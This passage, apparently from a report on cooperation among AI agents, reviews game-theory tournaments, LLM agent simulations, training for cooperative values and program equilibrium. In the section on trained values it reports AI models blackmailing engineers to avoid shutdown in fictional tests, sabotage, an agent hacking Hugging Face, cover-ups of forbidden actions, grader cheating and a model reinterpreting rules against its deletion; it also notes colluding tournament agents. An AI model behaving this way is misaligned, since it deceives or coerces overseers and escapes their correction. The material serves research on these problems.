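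The other entrants also made it easier for tit for tat to win. Many knew the results of the first tournament and designed programs that would cooperate with tit for tat, and the average program cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues ran a tournament with 272 programs, Borufsen's placed 16th, the highest of the original entries. Most of the top programs had been trained automatically, and they seemed to exploit weaker opponents. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, drew random sets of entrants from 195 strategies. In their tournaments without errors, tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking.

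Tit for tat also performs badly when players make errors, which researchers call noise. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating defections. Each then averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Another mistake can leave them both defecting. In a long enough match, even a small, constant error rate brings the average down to 2.25. Borufsen's program can escape such cycles, and it finished ahead of tit for tat when Knight and colleagues added a 1% chance of error.

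The winners of a 2004 anniversary tournament cooperated only with their own team. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its researchers, who had submitted 60 of the 233 entries, had won with colluding agents. Rogers, Dash and colleagues describe in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* how team members recognised each other by a prearranged sequence of opening moves and then helped one member win. A company that supplied a large share of the agents in a market might be able to do the same.

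### A small example of selection

Successful agents become more common in a market, unlike in a tournament, where the entrants stay the same. Suppose 12 agents each play a ten-round match against every other agent. One agent, picked at random, then drops out, and a copy of another takes its place. An agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its points.

Two of the 12 agents, or 17%, always defect, so defectors tend to spread if the next copy has a more than 17% chance of being a defector.

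| The other ten agents | Points for each of them | Points for each defector | Chance that the next copy is a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten always cooperate | 270 | 510 | 27% |
| Ten play tit for tat | 288 | 150 | 9% |
| Five of each | 270 (always cooperate), 288 (tit for tat) | 330 | 19% |

Defectors spread among unconditional cooperators because they collect 5 points in every round against them. Against tit for tat, defectors collect 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round. Unconditional kindness can also harm others. In the mixed population, the five agents that always cooperate give the defectors enough points to spread, even though the other five retaliate.

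Reciprocity can also succeed among defectors, but only if more than one agent practices it. A single tit-for-tat player among 11 defectors scores 99 points, while each defector scores 114. Two tit-for-tat players among 10 defectors score 120 each, compared with 118 for each defector, because the two cooperate when they play each other.

Matches must also last long enough for retaliation to matter. If they had only two rounds, the two defectors among ten tit-for-tat players would each score 62 points, and the tit-for-tat players would each score 56. Glynatsi and Knight found that strategies which mostly defect came top when each round had at least a one-in-ten chance of being the last.

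### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used this kind of selection to test attitudes that people might give to language models. They told ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and to describe in words a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT-4o then turned each description into code. The researchers collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and prompt style.

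Every strategy played 1,000-round matches against all the others from the same model and prompt. In some tournaments, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to the opposite. The table shows average points per round with the basic prompt.

| Model and chance of error | Two cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Two aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, none | 3.00 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.81 |
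| ChatGPT-4o, 10% | 2.62 | 1.69 | 2.17 | 1.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none | 2.99 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% | 2.07 | 1.53 | 1.45 | 1.51 |

Each round is a prisoner's dilemma, but when there are no errors, a user who chooses an attitude for a whole match is playing an assurance game. Most cooperative strategies resembled tit for tat, so aggressive ones couldn't exploit them for long.

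Errors hurt Claude's cooperative strategies most. They scored 2.07 points against each other, less than the 2.25 that two plain tit-for-tat players would score. They did better when Claude first planned for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted the plan to the game. Willis and colleagues suggest that the realistic setting helped Claude allow for accidents.

Neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones, so cooperation was close to these models' default. Willis and colleagues suspect this comes from training intended to align the models with human values. Claude also often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing findings, but it complied once the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

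### Where the populations end up

To simulate selection, Willis and colleagues started with 12 players and copied successful ones, as in the example above. A player kept its attitude but drew a new strategy with that attitude for every match. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each condition, ending each run when all 12 players had the same attitude.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table shows how often the population became entirely aggressive with the basic prompt. The population started with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive players and two of each other attitude.

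| Model | Equal start, no errors | Equal start, 10% errors | Aggressive majority, no errors | Aggressive majority, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
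| *If attitude made no difference* | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, aggression usually did badly, even when most players started out aggressive. The exception was ChatGPT-4o, whose aggressive strategies did better against each other than its cooperative strategies did against them, so aggressive players could remain the majority.

Errors usually made aggressive outcomes more common. Willis and colleagues think this is because a player can no longer tell whether an opponent defected on purpose, so restrained aggression may go unpunished. But most of the figures with errors are still below the bottom row. Errors mainly weakened the advantage of cooperation, so the outcome depended more on chance and the starting mix. With other prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly exceeded the bottom row, reaching 77% with errors and an aggressive majority at the start.

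Strategies written with an aggressive attitude also did better when the model was asked to criticise and rewrite its strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, starting from an aggressive majority without errors, the share of aggressive outcomes rose from 12% to 59%. But the rewritten strategies were much less aggressive. Before rewriting, two aggressive strategies playing each other earned 1.00 point each per round, the same as two players who always defect. After rewriting, they earned 2.43 each. The "aggressive" strategies may therefore survive competition largely because rewriting makes them more cooperative.

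The differences between models don't show which company's training makes agents more cooperative. Each newer company's strategies also depended on how well its own model could turn them into code, and the two Google models differed considerably from each other.

### More players and larger groups

An agent can reward or punish a single opponent directly, but this is much harder in a large group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each had one of three models and told it to be either selfish or collective (putting the group's welfare first). After each set of games, users were more likely to copy the model and attitude of someone who had earned more, and they occasionally changed either their model or their attitude at random.

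The agents played one of three games for 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each player can contribute one unit to a fund, which is doubled and split equally among all players. In the collective-risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster. In the shared-resource game, players harvest from a stock that may run out if too many take a lot. The table shows the results after about 2,000 generations of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the group could earn and 100% at the highest.

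| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of 4, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, which then earn enough for others to copy them. The agents saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't single out a defector.

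These results differ from those of the two-player experiments, where cooperation succeeded, but the conditions were also very different. GPT-5.4 Mini was used in both. In the two-player game, its populations became aggressive at most 12% of the time when they started with equal numbers of each attitude and there were no errors. In the groups of 64, its selfish version was the most common choice in two of the three games.

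### When users choose the agent

Competition can also remove a cooperative default, as the public goods game shows. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated so readily that even its all-selfish groups did well, while all-selfish groups of GPT-5.4 Mini earned close to the minimum. But in groups of 64, when users could choose between models, 65% ended up with selfish GPT-5.4 Mini and only 16% with selfish Gemini. In such a setting, a developer that makes its agents more cooperative may lose users to one that doesn't.

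Early success may not last either. *CoopEval* (2026) gives examples of language models that did well in a mixed starting population but lost ground as more successful ones became common. Their early success may have depended on opponents that later disappeared.

Studies that only pair agents running on the same model can't detect this kind of competition. Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) tested selection in a game about giving to others, but every population used only one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents cooperated most and GPT-4o's least. These results show how agents treat others running on the same model, but not which model people would keep using if agents from different models met.

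A developer can try to help a cooperative agent compete, for example by teaching it to retaliate and to recover from errors. Training can also change a model's tendencies, but users will still compare the results. Willis and colleagues expect agents in large groups to need outside support, such as reputations, ways to communicate or limits on what they may do. One developer may not be able to provide these for a whole market.

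The simulations probably make selection too efficient. Real users may not know how much other people's agents earn, and they may stay with a product out of loyalty or because switching is a nuisance. Some may also care how their agent treats others.

Users may also measure success differently from the simulations, which copy agents that earn a lot of points. In the two-player game without errors, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies beat cooperative opponents by 2.09 points to 1.55, but two cooperative strategies playing each other got 3 points each, so the simulations favour cooperation here. A company racing for a single prize may care more about finishing ahead of its rival, and the aggressive agent is the better choice for that.

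## Training AI systems to be cooperative

Unlike a prompt, which sets an agent's attitude for one job, training can give an agent tendencies that it brings to every job. A developer might therefore train its agents to be considerate even when users don't ask for it. Early research used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The researchers made each agent's rewards also depend on what the other agents received. Developers of language models rely more on written descriptions of the character they want, and it is less clear how much of these descriptions a model learns.

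### Generosity, guilt and envy as formulas

The simplest change is to make an agent generous by having it add w times the other party's payoff to its own. As before, it then returns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if w is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w to the agent and defecting is worth 1 + w, so it cooperates if w is above one quarter. An agent with w above two thirds therefore cooperates whatever the other party does.

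When an agent's generosity is between one quarter and two thirds, it does the opposite of its partner, defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. Two such agents can settle into an equilibrium in which one always cooperates and the other always defects, so a moderate amount of generosity doesn't produce mutual cooperation.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a different formula. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed it in 1999 to explain why people often turn down unequal deals. With N agents, the value of an outcome to agent i is

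Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where r is an agent's payoff and each sum covers all the other agents j. The number α measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator scores 5 points to the cooperator's 0. It values that outcome at 5 − 5β, where β is the weight it gives to guilt about being ahead. This is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation if β is above 0.4. The agent still defects against a defector, because cooperating would put it behind, and guilt applies only when it is ahead. It would value cooperating at −5α, where α is the weight it gives to being behind, compared with 1 for defecting.

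| Agent | Both cooperate | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous, w = 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Generous, w = 0.7 | 5.1 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Guilty, β = 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Guilty and envious, β = 0.6, α = 1 | 3 | 2 | −5 | 1 |

Two guilty agents are therefore in an assurance game, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Envy makes cooperation riskier for them. When the guilt weight β is 0.6, an agent without envy cooperates if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If the envy weight α is 1, that threshold rises to 86%.

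### Agents that pick apples

Hughes and colleagues tested these rewards in two simple video games, each with five agents that earned 1 point for every apple they picked. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when too much waste collects in the water supply, so some agents have to leave the apples and clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and an area picked bare never recovers. An agent could also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

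Selfish agents did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. Groups of five guilty agents did well in Cleanup, where two of the five regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest.

Envy had no benefit in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent could restrain the other four by fining them when they took too much. The group lost huge numbers of points to these fines. In another game, envious agents removed a richer neighbour's apples although they gained nothing by it. The Cooperative AI Foundation says punitiveness can support cooperation or cause conflict, depending on the context.

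The altered rewards worked partly by making the games easier to learn. Taking too many apples brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, so a learning agent has trouble connecting the two. Guilt and envy impose a penalty immediately. When the researchers delayed that penalty, it no longer helped.

Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and they succeeded in Cleanup only when they made up a large part of the group. A developer that trained only its own agents this way couldn't count on the same result among other companies' agents.

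### Mixing selfish and generous agents

Some of the same researchers later borrowed another idea from psychology. A person's social value orientation is how they prefer to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express a division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

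The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle θ*, and it learns to maximise

Uᵢ = rᵢ − k|θ* − θ|,

where k determines how much it minds missing the target.

This differs from generosity because the angle depends only on how the agents divide the rewards, not on how large the rewards are. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give an angle of 45°. If k is large enough, an agent with a 45° target acts like a guilty agent, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. An agent with a 90° target always cooperates.

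McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The agents played in random groups of five. Every agent in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around an average. The equality scale in the table runs from 0, where one agent received all the reward, to 1, where every agent received the same amount.

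| Population | Total reward, Harvest | Equality, Harvest | Total reward, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Altruists earned a lot in total, but a few of them received most of it. Each altruist wanted the others to have all the apples, but someone had to take them, so most worked for the group while a few did the picking. The mixed populations with a high average target shared their rewards much more equally.

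McKee and colleagues credit the variety of targets for this, but their experiment can't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of the average target. They trained no uniform population at 75°, which may be a better target than 90°. At 45°, where they trained both kinds of population, the difference in total reward was small.

The researchers had complete control over the reward formula but didn't get exactly the character they had specified. In the two populations they examined closely, agents with higher targets left more apples to regrow or cleaned more waste, but they generally behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets required.

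An agent trained only with partners like itself may miss a chance to cooperate with a different kind of partner. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) therefore studies agents with different social value orientations as a source of more varied training partners.

### Reasoning models that contribute little

Language models first learn from human writing, so they may have cooperative habits before anyone trains them to cooperate. They may also lose these habits when developers train them for something else. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

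Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to pay into a fund, which grew by 60% before the players split it equally. With all seven in the same group, a player got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, so each player could earn the most by contributing nothing.

Before contributing, each copy chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't. Members of the first group could spend one token to give another member one token or to take away three. They had a separate budget of 20 tokens for this and could keep any they didn't spend. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. The prompts included the rules but no goal for the models to pursue.

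| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
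| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

People in the earlier experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The four ordinary models never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, while the two o1 models did so more than half the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

The results for o3-mini complicate this conclusion. It contributed more on average when it reasoned at greater length. At high effort, though, its choices were split between large and very small contributions, and its average payoff fell below the 40 tokens players would earn if nobody contributed, so punishments must have destroyed more than the contributions added. The reasoning models also differ from the ordinary ones in other parts of their training. A cleaner test would train the same model with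 and without reasoning and keep the rest of the training identical.

Tests of newer models don't show that they generally free-ride. In Huynh's collective-risk games, four of the five models contributed even when doing so helped nobody. But some of them ran without extended reasoning, so the games don't establish whether reasoning makes a model more selfish. That question is worth investigating further because o3 withheld information in Yadav's experiment.

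The goal a model infers may matter as much as its attitude to others. A developer that trains a model on problems with a correct answer may teach it to treat social dilemmas the same way, and the textbook answer to a one-round public goods game is to contribute nothing.

### What developers write down

Two leading developers publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for Claude itself. It covers the company's general-access Claude models, and Anthropic also has specialised models that it doesn't fully fit. The document uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", partly because Anthropic expects a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts.

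In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits on the model's behaviour, companies that build applications direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both.

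In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, in contrast to the constitution, which emphasizes character. He objects that OpenAI removed or reduced passages about kindness and loving humanity when it did the same to its guidance on style, because he doesn't consider loving humanity a matter of style.

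This difference could affect how an agent treats its user's rivals. An agent with a kind character might show a rival some of that kindness without being told to, while an agent whose first value is faithfulness would mainly adopt its user's attitude to the rival, within the limits on harm.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the October revision, OpenAI argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. A rule that made every agent generous to its user's competitors would raise the same problem, because many users would disagree with it.

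Some of the new provisions affect other people and other agents. Mowshowitz reports that a model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. It should also support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, and treat the side effects of its actions as real even if it seems to be in a simulation. But the principle of controlling and communicating side effects now ranks lower, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little difference in practice.

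Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the revision followed growing scrutiny after one of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

Grading a model's answers during training is one weak point. Developers often use another AI model as the judge. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that such judges apply a rule less strictly when it is part of a longer list. In one case, an AI system had told a user to give a 10-year-old melatonin for a few weeks, without suggesting they consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the rule as part of the Model Spec.

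In every model that Liao and colleagues tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Training the judge and writing clearer rules helped, but prompting the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. A rule about dealing fairly with other agents could therefore be applied less consistently as a developer adds more rules.

### Whether trained values carry over

A developer can't train a model on every situation in which it might harm a rival or break a bargain, so the training has to work in situations the model hasn't seen. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic after Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

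In most of their experiments, the researchers gave further training to older Claude models and measured how often these misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI system behaved well. Some of these involved rivalry between AI systems. In one, a system that assessed damage to ships faced a comparison with a faster competitor, and in emails, staff suggested sabotaging the competitor.

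Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI system also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But this kind of training can hide misbehaviour outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did.

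Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a person, not the AI system, faced the dilemma. The person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave advice that followed Anthropic's constitution. This set had about 3 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), compared with about 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

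Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at harmlessness, so the result doesn't show whether good values would survive training that rewards a model for beating its competitors. The researchers say their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if the training environment encouraged it.

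Research on other models also suggests that explanations help. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports on work by Chloe Li and others in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They had models read documents explaining a set of values before showing them examples of the intended behaviour. In tests where an agent learned that it faced shutdown, harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another.

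A smaller experiment shows that an explanation can change what a model learns. Li's team trained two copies of a model on identical preferences about cheese. One copy had first read that the preferences reflected pro-American values, and it later leaned towards pro-American policy positions. The other had read that they reflected a concern for affordability, and it came to prefer accessible art and fashion. Similarly, a model that learned to share in a game might generalise from the reason it was given for sharing, such as fairness or loyalty to its own side.

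The Decoder reports that models with only a list of rules tended to reinterpret them to excuse harmful acts. One argument was that the model's own deletion was an irreversible action of the kind a rule was meant to prevent. Li's team had not tested whether the benefits of explanation last through reinforcement learning.

Bad behaviour learned in one kind of task can also spread to others in surprising ways, or fail to spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it became immoral in general, even naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated and hacked in tasks with a grader, but otherwise behaved no worse than the normal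 version. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

If cooperative tendencies can be confined in the same way, a model might be considerate in conversation but ruthless whenever it sees a score. Many social dilemma experiments show the model a score, and so do markets. A model's behaviour in a game might then be a poor guide to how it treats people elsewhere, but a better guide to how it would trade or compete for a company.

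Anthropic's own researchers don't regard the problem as solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), whose team studies the internal workings of models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update dates from December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*.

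The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that particular methods carried over to particular tests, but that the most obvious method carried over badly. Lindsey's judgement comes after incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Better results on tests of blackmail evidently didn't prevent every other kind of misbehaviour.

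Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a fictional dilemma when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model then partly abandons the character its safety training gave it and falls back on what it learned from stories about AI. This limit matters particularly for agents working for other companies, because a company that gives its agent a new name and a competitive role might unintentionally weaken the effect of the developer's training.

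None of these experiments on values measured how a model treats other agents in a social dilemma. A direct test would be to train a model on explanations of why fair dealing matters, then put it in unfamiliar negotiations where it could gain by breaking a promise. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund research on how cooperative tendencies arise in training and whether they withstand further optimisation.

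Such a test would also need to distinguish a model that values cooperation from one that cooperates because it expects a reward. Researchers can look for the difference in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason the team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

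## Why well-meant agents can still fail together

Even if training gave every agent exactly the character its developer intended, the agents could still produce a result that nobody wanted. Suppose two selfish owners each have an agent that serves them perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents defect, so each owner gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got if both had cooperated, even though neither agent disobeyed or made a mistake.

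Making one agent kinder doesn't solve the problem. If A's agent always cooperates and B's agent stays selfish, A gets 0 points and B gets 5. The owners' total rises from 2 points to 5, but A is worse off and has good reason to go back to a selfish agent. Even if both agents always cooperated, each owner could gain 2 points by making its agent selfish.

### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which several people, the principals, each hand a decision to one agent. It separates control, whether an agent does what its principal wants, from cooperation, whether the agents do well together. Each depends on alignment and capability, so there are four measures, all running from 0 to 1.

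| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | How well its preferences match its principal's | How close it comes to the best reply to what the others do |
| The group | How well the agents' preferences match each other | How much of the possible gain from cooperating the agents achieve |

Individual alignment is 1 − ½‖û − u‖, where û and u are the payoffs of the principal and the agent, rescaled so that only their preferences matter, not their units. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. Individual capability is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the attainable payoff that the agent misses, given what the others do.

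By these measures, A has failed to control the kind agent. If the agent cares equally about both owners, its alignment with a selfish A is only about 0.45 under the formula from the researchers' simulations. If it is supposed to care only about A, its capability against a defector is 0, because it gets the worst possible payoff.

Collective alignment measures how far each agent is from an imaginary agent that wants the highest total for everyone. It is about 0.08 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.37 in the assurance game, where rushing past a careful rival earns 2 points instead of 5.

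The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose compared with their best possible outcome. It becomes simple when every agent has exactly its principal's payoffs and always plays a best reply. The principals' average loss is then at most

(1 − C)(w* − w₀),

where C is the agents' collective capability, w* is the highest average payoff they could reach and w₀ is the average payoff in their worst equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, w* is 3 and w₀ is 1. Two agents that defect have a collective capability of 0, so the limit is 2 points, which is exactly what each owner loses.

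When control is imperfect, the limit rises by two terms, one that grows as the agents' preferences depart from their principals' and one that grows as the agents make more mistakes. Collective alignment instead limits how far the best possible outcome can fall short of an ideal in which everyone gets their favourite result. For example, two self-driving cars may both be able to find the fastest road, but they can't both have it to themselves.

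Perfect control over each agent guarantees very little if the agents don't cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two perfectly aligned and capable agents can face a game whose only equilibrium loses almost the whole range between the best and worst payoffs. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4.9, 0.1 and 0, mutual defection would give each player 0.1 instead of the 4.9 from mutual cooperation, a loss of 96% of that range.

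Agents can fail together even when they want almost the same thing. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that each provide part of a service and choose the quality of their part, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 points if its own part is worse or 2 if the parts are equally good.

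If both agents choose 7, each gets 9 points. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and its partner then does best by dropping to 5. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 points. A longer scale makes the agents' disagreement tiny but doesn't remove the problem. If quality went up to 1,000, the same small bonus would still lead both agents to choose 0.

Perfect control and collective capability don't guarantee the best total for the principals. If one agent expresses its principal's wishes in larger units, a group of agents that maximises the agents' total will favour that principal. The result is still efficient, in that no principal could do better without another doing worse, but it may be unfair.

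Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes, varying one measure at a time and keeping the others at 0.9. Principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate easily in such small games. Capability was also harder to estimate from observed play, since an observer can't see what else the agents could have done.

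### Programs that read each other

Software can make the kind of conditional commitment that resolves the prisoner's dilemma without a contract, because one program can read another. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers owners who each submit a program that can read the other's text before it acts. Both could submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. These are the payoffs if the owners choose between this matching program and two simpler ones, with A's payoff first:

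| | B always cooperates | B always defects | B matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| A always defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A matches | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B submits the matching program, A gets 3 points by submitting the same program and at most 1 point by submitting any other. The same is true for B, so neither has a reason to change. The two agents cooperate even though they meet only once and both owners are selfish. But the owners are also in equilibrium if both submit a program that always defects, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

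Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support many other outcomes in many other games, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

The matching program is so fragile that if one programmer renames a variable, the texts differ and both agents defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the problem with two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, compared with 30,000 if both clean streets. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. AI systems managing these funds would probably contain code about their own causes, so their texts wouldn't match.

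### Proofs instead of matching texts

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces comparing programs' texts with testing their behaviour. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements.

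When FairBot meets a copy of itself, the reasoning looks circular, since each copy is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the circle:

1. Let φ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there is a proof of φ, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true.
3. The proof system can establish this conditional statement by examining FairBot's code.
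4. Löb's theorem says that a system which can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ.
5. A proof of φ therefore exists, so both copies find it and cooperate.

The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since formalized the theory of such limited programs in the proof-checking language Lean, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

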